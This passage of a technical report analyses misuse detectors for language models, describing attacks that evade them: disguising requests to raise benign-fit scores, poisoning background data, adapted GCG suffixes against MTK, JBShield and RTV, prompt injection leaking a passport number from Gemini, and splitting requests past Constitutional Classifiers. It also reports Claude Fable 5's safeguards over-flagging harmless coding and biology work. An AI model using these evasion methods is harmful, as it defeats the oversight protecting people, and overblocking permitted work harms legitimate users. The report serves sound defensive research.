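At least backgrounds need only benign prompts. A separate detector for each group would also need harmful ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the error of a probe, defined as 1 − AUROC, falls as the number of labelled examples D rises. For a model with N billion parameters, they fit the formula

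E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, 0.5 is the error of guessing, and B is a constant that depends on the family of models. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, B was 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 family. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives half of the possible improvement at about 1,300 labels and 90% of it at about 11,600. At that rate, 200 separate detectors would need 2.3 million labels.

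Other models might need far fewer labels. B was only 400 for the Qwen3.5 family, and larger models learn from fewer labels. But Wu and Wei measure AUROC, not detection at a low false-positive rate.

### Over-flagging in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a documented case of false positives on real user traffic. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, classifiers checked every request for signs of offensive hacking, dangerous biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. In the developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) call the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and say that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

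Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified flags as well as mistaken ones, and it counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, flags in 5% of sessions would correspond to flags on 0.26% of requests.

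An average over all sessions can also hide a higher rate for people in a particular field. The newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though it later got a normal answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), independent evaluators could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The overall rate can be below 5% even if the rate on one kind of work is 100%, provided that work is a small part of the traffic.

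Fable 5 also shows how the threat of attack can increase false positives. At launch, Anthropic planned to reduce the quality of answers about building frontier language models without telling the user. After criticism, it made these interventions visible. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, whereas it can target invisible ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. A narrow boundary is easier to find and avoid when users can see which attempts trigger the safeguard.

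Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and relaunched it with a new classifier to detect hacking. The company acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The trade report *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes forum complaints from users whose software work the classifier had blocked. These complaints can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with Anthropic's account.

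In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on updated data and said the new version would flag many fewer harmless requests. By September, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The page gives no figures, but it says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a threshold were set only on prompts that users type, those prompts would therefore not be exchangeable with this traffic, since a harmless user can trigger a flag with a document that someone else wrote.

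Anthropic says it reduces false positives for its later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, by tuning its classifiers and considering "a range of account trust signals". These signals could make the same text more or less likely to be flagged depending on who sends it. This kind of adjustment for each customer differs from background normalisation because a trust signal is evidence about the account, not the text.

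## What can an attacker who knows the normaliser change?

An attacker can lower a normalised score by making a request look less like misuse or more like ordinary traffic. The second method works because the detector subtracts a background score. In the Gaussian worked example, an attacker who raises the background estimate by 3 points cuts the detection rate from 69% to about 5%, well below the 14% the detector achieves without normalisation. How easily real attackers could do this depends on what they know, what they can observe and whether they can influence the data used to build the background model. Versions of the same problem affected spam filters and intrusion detectors long before chatbots existed.

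### Knowledge, feedback and influence

A threat model states what an attacker can know and do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for detectors of manipulated images. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and designs inputs against the unprotected model. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can try to fool the model and the detector together.

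NIST (2025) uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for a similar scale, and places adaptive attacks at the white-box end. But an attacker who knows only that a provider subtracts a background score can already adapt their attack to it.

Knowing the normaliser is separate from getting feedback on an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define three kinds of access to a language model: full access to its internals, access to its output scores, and access to its final output only. A misuse detector may reveal even less. If it blocks a reply, the attacker learns its decision, but if it silently flags the account for review, the attacker learns nothing.

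Some attackers can also influence the background model. If a provider refits it on recent traffic, every user can slightly change what it scores as ordinary.

| | Least | Intermediate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Unaware of the detector | Knows the method, including the normaliser | Has both models and the threshold |
| Feedback | None | Sees whether the detector flagged the input | Sees the scores |
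| Influence on the background data | None | Can add prompts | Can also choose how the provider labels them |

An attacker's knowledge of the detector and influence on the data vary independently. A former employee might have both models but no influence on the data, while an ordinary user might influence the data without knowing that a detector exists.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. Wagner and Soto (2002) argue in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that the owner of a widely used detector can hardly keep its code secret. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker also has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break.

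It is especially reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the background model. A provider can keep its examples of misuse private, but ordinary prompts are available in public collections such as WildChat and ToxicChat. If the background model is a general language model, the attacker may be able to download it or a similar one. Kloft and Laskov (2010) make the same point about network traffic in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Anyone who can watch the protected application sees roughly the harmless data that the detector learned from. An attacker will therefore often know more about the benign side of the subtraction than about the misuse side.

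### Two routes to a lower score

The argument that normalising helps attackers has three premises.

1. A normalised score is a misuse term minus a benign-fit term, so it falls if the misuse term falls or if the benign fit rises.
2. Without the normaliser, a rise in benign fit would not have lowered the score.
3. In language, an attacker can raise the benign fit cheaply and still make the same request.

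If all three are true, normalising gives attackers a cheap way past the detector that they did not have before.

Many changes to a prompt move both terms of the subtraction. Correcting the spelling, for instance, makes a prompt more probable under both the misuse model and the benign model, so most of the effect cancels. An attacker needs a change that makes the prompt more probable under the benign model but not under the misuse model. Two models that share most of their training, like the adapted voice models in speaker verification, should differ less often in this way, leaving the attacker fewer changes that work.

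The benign-fit route is only partly new. A detector that modelled only misuse would ignore benign fit, but few detectors work that way. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples has already learned which features suggest harmlessness, and a one-class detector measures only benign fit. Adding a background model to the classifier may worsen a weakness it already had.

Normalising can also stop an evasion that works against the raw detector. Suppose an attacker in the worked example writes in a blander style, which lowers the nuisance part of the score by 3 points. At 1% FPR, the raw detector's TPR falls from 14% to 2%. The normalised detector's TPR stays at 69%, because the background estimate also falls by 3 points.

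The conclusion depends most on the premise that the attack takes little effort, which is also the hardest premise to establish by argument. A user can surround a request with almost any text, and everyone knows what ordinary writing looks like. But the added text has to score as ordinary under the provider's particular model, and the chatbot still has to find and answer the request. Also, not every detector adds up evidence word by word. If the detector reads activations, extra text could change both the benign fit and the misuse term, in directions that are hard to predict. Only adaptive attacks on actual detectors can measure how much effort the attack takes.

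### The worked example under attack

In the example, an attack adds 4 points to the detector's score, and the normalised detector flags anything above 3.29. If the attacker raises the background estimate by 1 point without changing the misuse signal, the normalised detector's TPR falls from 69% to 42%. It falls to 18% with a rise of 2 points and to about 5% with a rise of 3. The raw detector does not use the background estimate, so its TPR stays at 14%.

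If an attacker finds misuse inputs that the background model rates as ordinary, the effect on the normalised score is the same as if the model had been contaminated with misuse, even though the model has no fault. Benign data would not reveal the problem in either case.

Normalised and raw detection are equal when the background estimate rises by

Δb = Δs × (1 − SD(s − b) / SD(s)),

where Δs is the attack's effect on the raw score. With Δs = 4 and standard deviations of 1.41 and 3.16, this gives the 2.2 points found earlier. The threshold does not appear in the formula, so the break-even point is the same at every FPR. A stricter threshold still makes the loss more severe: at 0.1% FPR, a 3-point rise cuts the TPR from 40% to 0.9%.

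A better background model tolerates somewhat more manipulation, and the break-even point would rise to 2.7 points if the model estimated the nuisance perfectly. The break-even point can never reach 4, because the attack raises the score by 4 points, and an attacker who raises the background estimate by the same amount cancels the whole signal.

### Benign words in spam

Spammers tried the benign-fit route on email filters. A naive Bayes filter, a standard design of the time, treats the words of a message as independent and computes

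log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)].

Apart from the constant at the front, this is the misuse-against-benign likelihood ratio. Any word more common in legitimate mail than in spam contributes a negative term, so adding it to a message lowers the score.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum-entropy filter is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word directly and has no separate model of legitimate mail. The table gives the number of added words needed.

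| What the spammer has to go on | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary, with words chosen at random | No number suffices | No number suffices |
| Lists of common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Such lists, plus examples of spam for comparison | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| About 3,000–4,300 test messages to the filter | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000–69,000 test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

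Adding words to make spam fit the benign model better was not always easy. Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers already added them to their mail. Common words helped so little that a spammer would have needed around a thousand of them. A spammer who knew what distinguished legitimate mail from spam could divide that number by about six to eight in the best cases, and feedback from the filter reduced it much further.

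The maximum-entropy filter was the easier of the two to beat when the attacker had feedback, even though it had no background model. It had learned large negative weights for some words, which lowered the score as a background model would. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary classifier can have the same weakness.

Lowd and Meek fixed the false-positive rate at 10%, partly because many of the users' labels were wrong. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable. A lower false-positive rate requires a higher score threshold, which leaves more spam just above the threshold, where a small reduction in score is enough to evade the filter. This is discouraging for misuse detectors, which have to work at false-positive rates of 1% or far below.

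Lowd and Meek also considered making the filter answer inconsistently to frustrate people who probe it. They expected this to achieve little, since an attacker can send more test messages and average out the noise, while the deliberate mistakes harm ordinary users. Retraining the filters worked. Word lists found with test messages had cut blocked spam by 63% to nearly 100%, and after retraining on messages containing such words, blocking returned to within 0.2% of its original level. But they tested the retrained filters on the same word lists, so the result depends on a provider being able to obtain labelled examples and retrain before attackers change their lists.

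The word counts don't carry over to language models, because a language model's probability for a word depends on everything before it, whereas in a naive Bayes filter each word contributes a fixed amount wherever it appears.

### Mimicry in intrusion detection

Wagner and Soto studied an attacker who imitates normal behaviour. Their target was pH, a program that monitors other programs' system calls (requests to the operating system). It learns which short sequences of calls occur in normal use and treats unfamiliar ones as signs of an attack. It is therefore a one-class detector, which scores behaviour only by how well it fits the benign model.

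Let A be the set of all sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Evasion is possible exactly when some sequence is in both sets. For a chatbot, A would contain the prompts that score below the threshold, and M the prompts that get the attacker a useful answer.

In Wagner and Soto's case the sets overlapped. Nearly every system call could serve as harmless padding, so the same attack had many versions, and a search program found one with no unfamiliar sequences. They assumed that the attacker knew how pH worked and could approximate its record of normal behaviour by examining similar computers.

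Three of the calls in the original attack could not appear in any accepted sequence, however, so Wagner and Soto had to settle for a different, though still harmful, outcome. They acknowledge that they tested only one attack on one application, and that they checked the disguised sequence against the learned record without running it on a protected machine.

They advise designers to keep the model of normal behaviour as minimal and precise as possible, because an attacker can imitate anything it includes. This conflicts with the usual way of reducing false positives. A provider whose detector keeps flagging chemists would add harmless chemistry to the benign data, which an attacker could then use as a disguise. A narrow background model would annoy few customers of a bank's help service but many users of a general chatbot.

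### Detectors that learn from live traffic

An attacker who can influence the background data can change the model of normal inputs instead of imitating normal inputs, which is called data poisoning. Kloft and Laskov worked out the limits of data poisoning for a simple one-class detector that stores the average of past harmless inputs and flags anything more than a distance r from it. The detector updates the average with each input it accepts. The attacker can add inputs but can't alter existing ones, and tries to pull the average towards an attack input until the detector accepts that input.

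The number of inputs an attacker needs depends on whether the detector discards old examples. Suppose it starts with n examples and the attacker wants a shift of D, measured in units of r. If the detector keeps every example, this takes at least n(e^D − 1) accepted inputs. If it keeps only n examples and replaces old ones with new inputs, nD accepted inputs are enough. With n = 1,000, a shift of 2 takes at least 6,389 accepted inputs in the first case, while 2,000 are enough in the second.

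Permanent memory hardly helps against attacks that are already close to normal. The 20 kinds of web server attack that Kloft and Laskov tested lay only 0.06 to 0.18 of a radius outside the boundary. A shift of 0.18 takes about 197 inputs with permanent memory and 180 without it.

The attacker's share of the traffic gives a firmer limit. Harmless inputs keep pulling the average back, so an attacker who supplies a share ν of the inputs can never expect to shift it by more than

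ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attack goes on. For the web attacks, this implied that success required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the most demanding range on one attack with a predicted limit of 15.2%, it failed with a share of 14% and succeeded with 16%.

In the invented service with a million prompts, 5% would be 50,000 prompts, which a provider would probably notice. But if one small customer or rare language has its own background built from 100 prompts, 5% is only five. Dividing the background into groups to reduce false positives therefore makes each group easier to poison.

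A background language model may also be easier to poison than an average. A flexible enough model can learn a narrow kind of text from a few examples without changing the probabilities it assigns to other text. In the earlier contamination example, misuse made up only 1% of the background data, but the model assigned one harmful prompt about 100 times the probability it should have.

Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-positive rate, and suspending updates and restoring a safe version of the model when the rate exceeds a limit (0.5% in their tests). Their detector accepts everything inside a sphere, so shifting the sphere towards an attack leaves some harmless inputs outside it and raises the false-positive rate. A flexible background model can come to score harmful text as ordinary without rejecting ordinary text, so the rate might never exceed the limit. Some attackers may even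 want false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that send junk until the operator turns the detector off.

Detectors that compare an input with stored examples are vulnerable in a similar way. MTK's detection rate for one attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples were drawn, and Tehabsim and colleagues recommend testing such detectors with several draws. They did not study poisoning, but such a large effect from random draws suggests that an attacker could benefit from even slight influence over the reference set.

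### The price of a disguise

The main objection to the two-route argument is that disguising a request as ordinary traffic may make it useless to the attacker. A chatbot might answer only the harmless part of a long prompt, or reply to an indirect question too vaguely to help. The attack that Wagner and Soto had to alter is a precedent.

In the worked example, 31% of undisguised attacks get past the normalised detector, compared with 95% of attacks whose disguise raises the background estimate by 3 points. If every undisguised attack that gets through earns a useful answer, the disguise would have to make about two-thirds of the answers useless before it stopped helping the attacker. If it made half of them useless, about 48% of disguised attacks would still earn a useful answer.

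Attackers can share a disguise once somebody has found it, which makes the effort of finding one a weaker deterrent. That effort matters more if each attempt risks detection. Someone who needed 3,000 test prompts to refine a disguise would leave a conspicuous record, unless they spread the prompts over many accounts or practised on a copy of the detector.

### Capping and combining scores

A provider can also limit how much the background model subtracts from the score. There are two precedents in spam filtering. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat as neutral any words an attacker could easily guess. Lowd and Meek similarly trained a maximum-entropy filter to use smaller weights. Their attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than a naive Bayes filter. They expected even smaller weights to reduce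 its accuracy on ordinary spam.

For a score with one background estimate b, the simplest cap replaces b with the smaller of b and a fixed limit c. The detector then flags an input when

s − min(b, c) > t.

With the correction capped, an input is flagged exactly when s − b > t or s > t + c. This is the same as running a normalised detector and a raw one, and flagging whatever either flags.

In the worked example, a provider could run each detector at 0.5% FPR, with thresholds of 3.64 on the normalised score and 8.15 on the raw score, and flag anything that either one flags. This is equivalent to capping the background subtraction at 4.5 points, and the total FPR can't exceed 1%. At these thresholds, the normalised detector alone catches 60% of undisguised attacks and the raw detector alone catches 9.5%. The combined TPR is therefore at least 60% if the attacker doesn't manipulate the background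 estimate, and at least 9.5% however far the attacker raises it.

Another option is to subtract only part of b. The table compares the rules at a total FPR of about 1%. The last two columns show results for attackers who lower the misuse signal from 4 points to 1.

| Rule | No disguise | b raised by 3 | b raised by 6 | Signal lowered by 3 | Signal lowered by 3, b raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
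| Raw score | 14% | 14% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Subtract all of b | 69% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Subtract half of b | 43% | 16% | 4% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Flag on either score | 62% | 12% | 9.5% | 4% | 1.2% |

Flagging on either score lowers the TPR by seven percentage points when nobody attacks the normaliser, but guarantees a minimum TPR when somebody does. Subtracting half of b lowers the TPR more in ordinary use but does better against a moderate disguise, and even beats the raw detector when the disguise is 3 points. However, a determined attacker can still push its TPR towards zero.

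In RAPID, the membership-inference method described earlier, a low raw score can override a high normalised score. This removes false positives, but it also makes evasion easier, which is the opposite of a cap's effect. If a detector flags only inputs that score high on both measures, an attacker needs to lower only one of them.

The floor is also no higher than the raw detector's performance, and a provider normally adds a background model because the raw detector is poor at low false-positive rates. A detection rate of 9.5% lets through about nine in ten disguised attacks. When the attacker softens the wording as well as imitating ordinary traffic, the combined rule catches 1.2% of attacks (last column), hardly more than the 1% it would catch by flagging prompts at random.

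## What happened when normalised detectors faced adaptive attackers?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would run the same adaptive attacker against the same detector with and without its background correction. The nearest evidence concerns MTK, which ranks a prompt's benign neighbours against harmful ones. When attackers with full knowledge of MTK adapted a suffix attack to it, its detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 95% to 76%. Four detectors that make no such comparison fell to 28% or less. But MTK's developers ran this test, probably on few prompts, and another suffix attack, older than MTK, evades it far more often.

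### Sorting the detectors

The failure of a perplexity filter is weak evidence about a score that subtracts a background model's log-probability, because the subtraction changes what an attacker has to do. Still, people often cite the failure of one kind of detector as evidence about another. The table sorts the detectors that researchers have tested against adaptive attackers. "Threshold-only" means the provider sets a cut-off on an uncorrected score.

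| Detector | What determines the score | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | Rank of benign neighbours among benign and harmful examples | Partly normalised |
| RTV | Distance to the nearer of two groups, harmless prompts and undisguised harmful requests | One-class |
| Perplexity filters | Fit to ordinary language | One-class |
| HiddenDetect, HSF, SaP, GradSafe | Signs of refusal or harm in the model's activations or gradients | Threshold-only |
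| JBShield | Two signs of harm in the activations, both of which must be strong | Threshold-only |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Output of classifiers trained on harmful and harmless exchanges | Threshold-only |

None of these detectors subtracts a background estimate from a finished misuse score. MTK's ranks come closest, although its final step is one-class.

### Full-knowledge attacks on MTK and its rivals

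Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, gave the attacker access to the language model, its gradients and the detector. They adapted GCG, the optimised-suffix attack, to search for a suffix that makes the model comply and also lowers the detector's score, with a weight that sets how much the second aim counts. They set each threshold on 200 benign prompts for a false positive rate of 5%, and then measured rates between 3% and 9%.

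The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | Unadapted attack, Llama 2 | Adapted attack, Llama 2 | Adapted attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

HSF caught few attacks on Llama 2 even before they were adapted, which is the only reason it seems to hold up fairly well there. On Vicuna, the adapted attacks completely evaded all four of the older detectors and still made the model comply 81% to 92% of the time.

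Attacking MTK was harder because its ranks change in jumps, so the search program can't follow their gradient. Zhang and colleagues gave the program three substitute objectives. The first moves the prompt's activations towards all the benign reference examples, and the second towards the nearest one. The third moves them towards the benign examples and away from the harmful ones, which combines the two routes to a lower score described earlier. They tested each objective on Llama 2 at nine weights, with 1,000 search steps per run. The table shows results for the smallest and largest weights.

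| Aim of the evasion | Weight | Model complies | MTK detects | Complies and evades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards all benign examples | 0.1 | 62% | 80% | 12% |
| Towards all benign examples | 0.9 | 21% | 29% | 15% |
| Towards the nearest benign example | 0.1 | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| Towards the nearest benign example | 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Towards benign, away from harmful | 0.1 | 72% | 76% | 17% |
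| Towards benign, away from harmful | 0.9 | 57% | 76% | 14% |

The first two rows show that an attacker can evade MTK, but as the weight on evasion rises and detection falls from 80% to 29%, the model also complies with far fewer of the prompts. The two-route argument left open the possibility that disguising a prompt would make it less effective. In the fourth row, the search produced prompts that neither worked nor escaped detection.

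Those failures raise MTK's headline TPR of 85%, which is an average over all 27 settings. Seven of those settings had a compliance rate of 5% or less and a TPR of 100%. An attacker would use the best setting in the sweep, where 19% of prompts both worked and evaded detection. That is slightly more than the 17% in the setting that Zhang and colleagues chose for comparing MTK with other detectors.

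The last column is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the compliance rate by the share of attacks that MTK missed, which is correct only if the two are independent. With 72% compliance and 24% missed, the share of attacks that both got compliance and escaped MTK could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

The number of attacks may also have been small. Under the third aim, the nine detection rates take only four values (71%, 76%, 81% and 95%), all multiples of 1/21 after rounding. If each rate came from 21 attacks, a measured 76% would be compatible with a true rate between about 53% and 92%.

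An attacker with a copy of the model and the detector can also test every prompt before sending it, so the provider would see only prompts that pass. If each run of the search had an independent 17% chance of success, ten runs would find at least one working, undetected prompt 84% of the time. Real runs on the same request are not independent, since some requests are harder to disguise than others, but the per-run figure still understates a patient attacker's chance of success.

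The more serious problem is that all these attacks are variations on GCG. In the audit by Tehabsim and colleagues, the older suffix attack SAA got past MTK almost every time on three of four models, at the same target FPR and without any knowledge of MTK. A full-knowledge attacker could have started from SAA. The adaptive test therefore measures only how well MTK resists one attack with three modifications, and MTK's worst-case performance is probably much worse than the test shows.

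It is also unclear why MTK did better than its rivals. The reason may be that it compares benign with harmful examples, or that the attacker had only a rough substitute for its gradient but an exact gradient for most of the other detectors. A gradient-free search, which tries changes and keeps those that lower the score, would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may exist, such as one that keeps a prompt's activations close to benign examples at every layer.

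### JBShield and the cost of requiring two signals

JBShield scores a model's activations for two signs of harm. The toxic concept separates harmful from harmless requests, and the jailbreak concept separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests without a disguise. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks based on GCG never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) repeated the test with stronger attacks.

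The attacker knew the model, JBShield's stored directions and both thresholds, and could run up to 600 search steps for each of 100 harmful requests. An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse rarely worked, because JBShield still caught nearly all of its prompts. An attack that only lowered JBShield's scores evaded detection more easily, but the model often gave no harmful answer. An attack that combined both aims produced prompts for 88 of the 100 requests, and 53.4% of those prompts, about 47, drew a harmful answer without being detected.

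Every prompt in that test scored above the jailbreak threshold but below the toxic threshold, which shows the weakness described earlier in rules that require two high scores. A detector that used the jailbreak score alone would have caught them all, though presumably with more false positives. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not help, and the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

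JBShield's second component changes the model's activations to steer it back towards refusing. With that component active, the best attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

### A Mahalanobis-based replacement

Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. RTV takes this measurement at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers.

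From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, RTV estimates a centre and a covariance matrix for each group in this 15-dimensional space. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group:

M(x) = min(d_harmless(x), d_harmful(x)).

Unlike a contrastive score, RTV's score is low for a plainly harmful request, so the request passes. RTV relies on the model to refuse such requests and looks only for prompts that resemble neither these nor benign requests. It is therefore a one-class detector whose "normal" class includes both groups, and its target FPR of 5% applies to the two together.

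Prompts from the attack on JBShield had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for each of the two normal groups. RTV caught all 164 attack prompts at 5% FPR and 133 (81%) at 1% FPR. But the attack targeted JBShield, so these results don't show how well RTV would detect prompts from attackers who know about it.

Derya and Sunar gave an attacker RTV's directions, centres, covariance matrices and threshold. They tried two versions of the attack on Llama 3 8B, with 100 requests each.

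| Attack | Detector | Undetected harmful answers | Average search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at JBShield | JBShield | 53.4% | 40 |
| Aimed at JBShield | RTV | 0% | 40 |
| Aimed at RTV, refusal suppressed at one layer | RTV | 4% | 526 |
| Aimed at RTV, refusal suppressed at two layers | RTV | 7% | 515 |

The model complied with about 95% of the prompts, so detection caused nearly all the failures. Derya and Sunar report a 13-fold increase in the attacker's effort, based on the average number of steps. Steps per success rose far more, from about 74 to 7,350, or roughly a hundredfold. The few successes under the stronger attack needed only 181 steps on average, which suggests that some requests are easy to disguise and that more steps would not help much with the others.

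They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. To stop the model refusing, a prompt has to move the model's activations away from the refusal direction. But to look harmless to RTV, it has to produce activations that align with that direction the way those of harmless prompts do.

The attack's formula gives a reason to doubt the result. As printed, the search minimises a quantity that grows as a prompt gets closer to the harmless group, so it would push prompts away from the group they should imitate. The sign may be a misprint, since other signs in the paper's formulas also disagree with its text. But in a pilot on 20 requests, the smallest of five weights on evasion worked best, as one would expect if the evasion term harmed the attack. A real conflict between the attack's aims could produce the same pattern. Until someone repeats the test, the 7% is weak evidence that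 RTV is robust.

Like MTK, RTV misses some attacks not adapted to it. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts. A full-knowledge attacker would do better to start from one of these prompts than from a GCG suffix.

Other detectors based on Mahalanobis distance have done worse. Derya and Sunar cite Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed detectors that apply this distance directly to a model's activations. Their attack altered the numbers into which the model converts its input. Someone typing into a chatbot cannot do that, so the result gives an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve with words.

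### Perplexity filtering for Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against prompt injections hidden in data that a model retrieves. It set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless data. The attacker tried to make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. The attacker could query the model, see its output and sometimes estimate output probabilities, but didn't know what the user and model had said to each other.

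Of the three attack methods, Actor Critic and TAP write readable instructions, and Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. The unadapted versions developed their text against a model without the filter, and the adapted versions against a model with it. The table shows how often the best text from each method succeeded on 500 test conversations.

| Attack | No defence | Filter, unadapted attack | Filter, adapted attack |
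|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Adapting to the filter helped only Actor Critic. Shi and colleagues suggest that a defence can make the search harder without making the model safer, by giving the search program a noisier signal. An attacker who knows about the filter can still send the unadapted text, so the relevant figure is the higher one in each row, which shows that the filter gave almost no protection against two of the three methods. The same caution applies to MTK, because its rough substitutes for a gradient may have misled the search.

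The filter seemed to do better in an earlier test on two Gemini 1.5 models. At 1% FPR, it caught 75% of Beam Search texts on one model and 69% on the other, though none from the two readable methods. However, a filter with a high average detection rate can still barely slow an attacker down, because the attacker can try several texts and keep reusing one that works.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that requiring fluent text makes attacks modestly harder. Under a filter that passes 99.9% of benign text, the best adapted attack succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter. Adapted attacks also did somewhat worse for the same amount of computing.

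Another defence in the Gemini study did much better. It shows a separate model only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, and asks whether the action makes sense. Adapted attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, because the attacker's text never reaches the checker directly. A background model lacks this protection because it scores the text the attacker writes. The defence may still miss a malicious action that looks like something the user wanted, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it blocks legitimate actions.

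A classifier that read the retrieved data limited adapted attacks to a success rate of 5% to 15% on Gemini 2.0. But the false-positive rate matters here too. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, a classifier of this kind wrongly flagged 31% of harmless emails with one model and 82% with the other.

### Trained classifiers without a background model

A provider can reach a low flag rate without normalising scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses classifiers trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and their thresholds depend partly on benign traffic.

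Its predecessor checked prompts with one classifier and replies with another. Red-teamers, who attack a system so that its owner can fix it, got past both by splitting requests into pieces or getting the model to disguise its replies, so that each part looked harmless on its own.

These disguises also made the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first disguise and to 32.3% with the second. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85%. In the previous section's worked example, a disguise stopped helping the attacker when it ruined about two-thirds of the answers. If that figure applied here, only the first disguise would still help.

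#### How the cascade and ensemble work

The first improvement was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. A weakness counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate per query fell by about half, but a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally strong.

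Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange. It sends suspicious ones to a more accurate second classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can have a high false-positive rate because a mistake there only uses some extra compute. In an intermediate version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage then flagged 0.5% of the harmless exchanges it received, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.05%.

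A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker who evades the first stage doesn't have to evade the second. In principle, JBShield has the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk in the intermediate version by setting the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections. JBShield's toxic threshold gave no such margin against the adapted attack.

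In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the language model's own activations, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced them. Training averages the probe's score over a run of consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot make a whole exchange look harmful. The second stage is an ensemble that combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's, which helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. For example, if the rule flags average scores above 0.6, it catches an attack that scores 0.3 on the probe and 0.95 on the classifier, since the average is 0.625. A rule that required both scores to exceed 0.6 would miss that attack.

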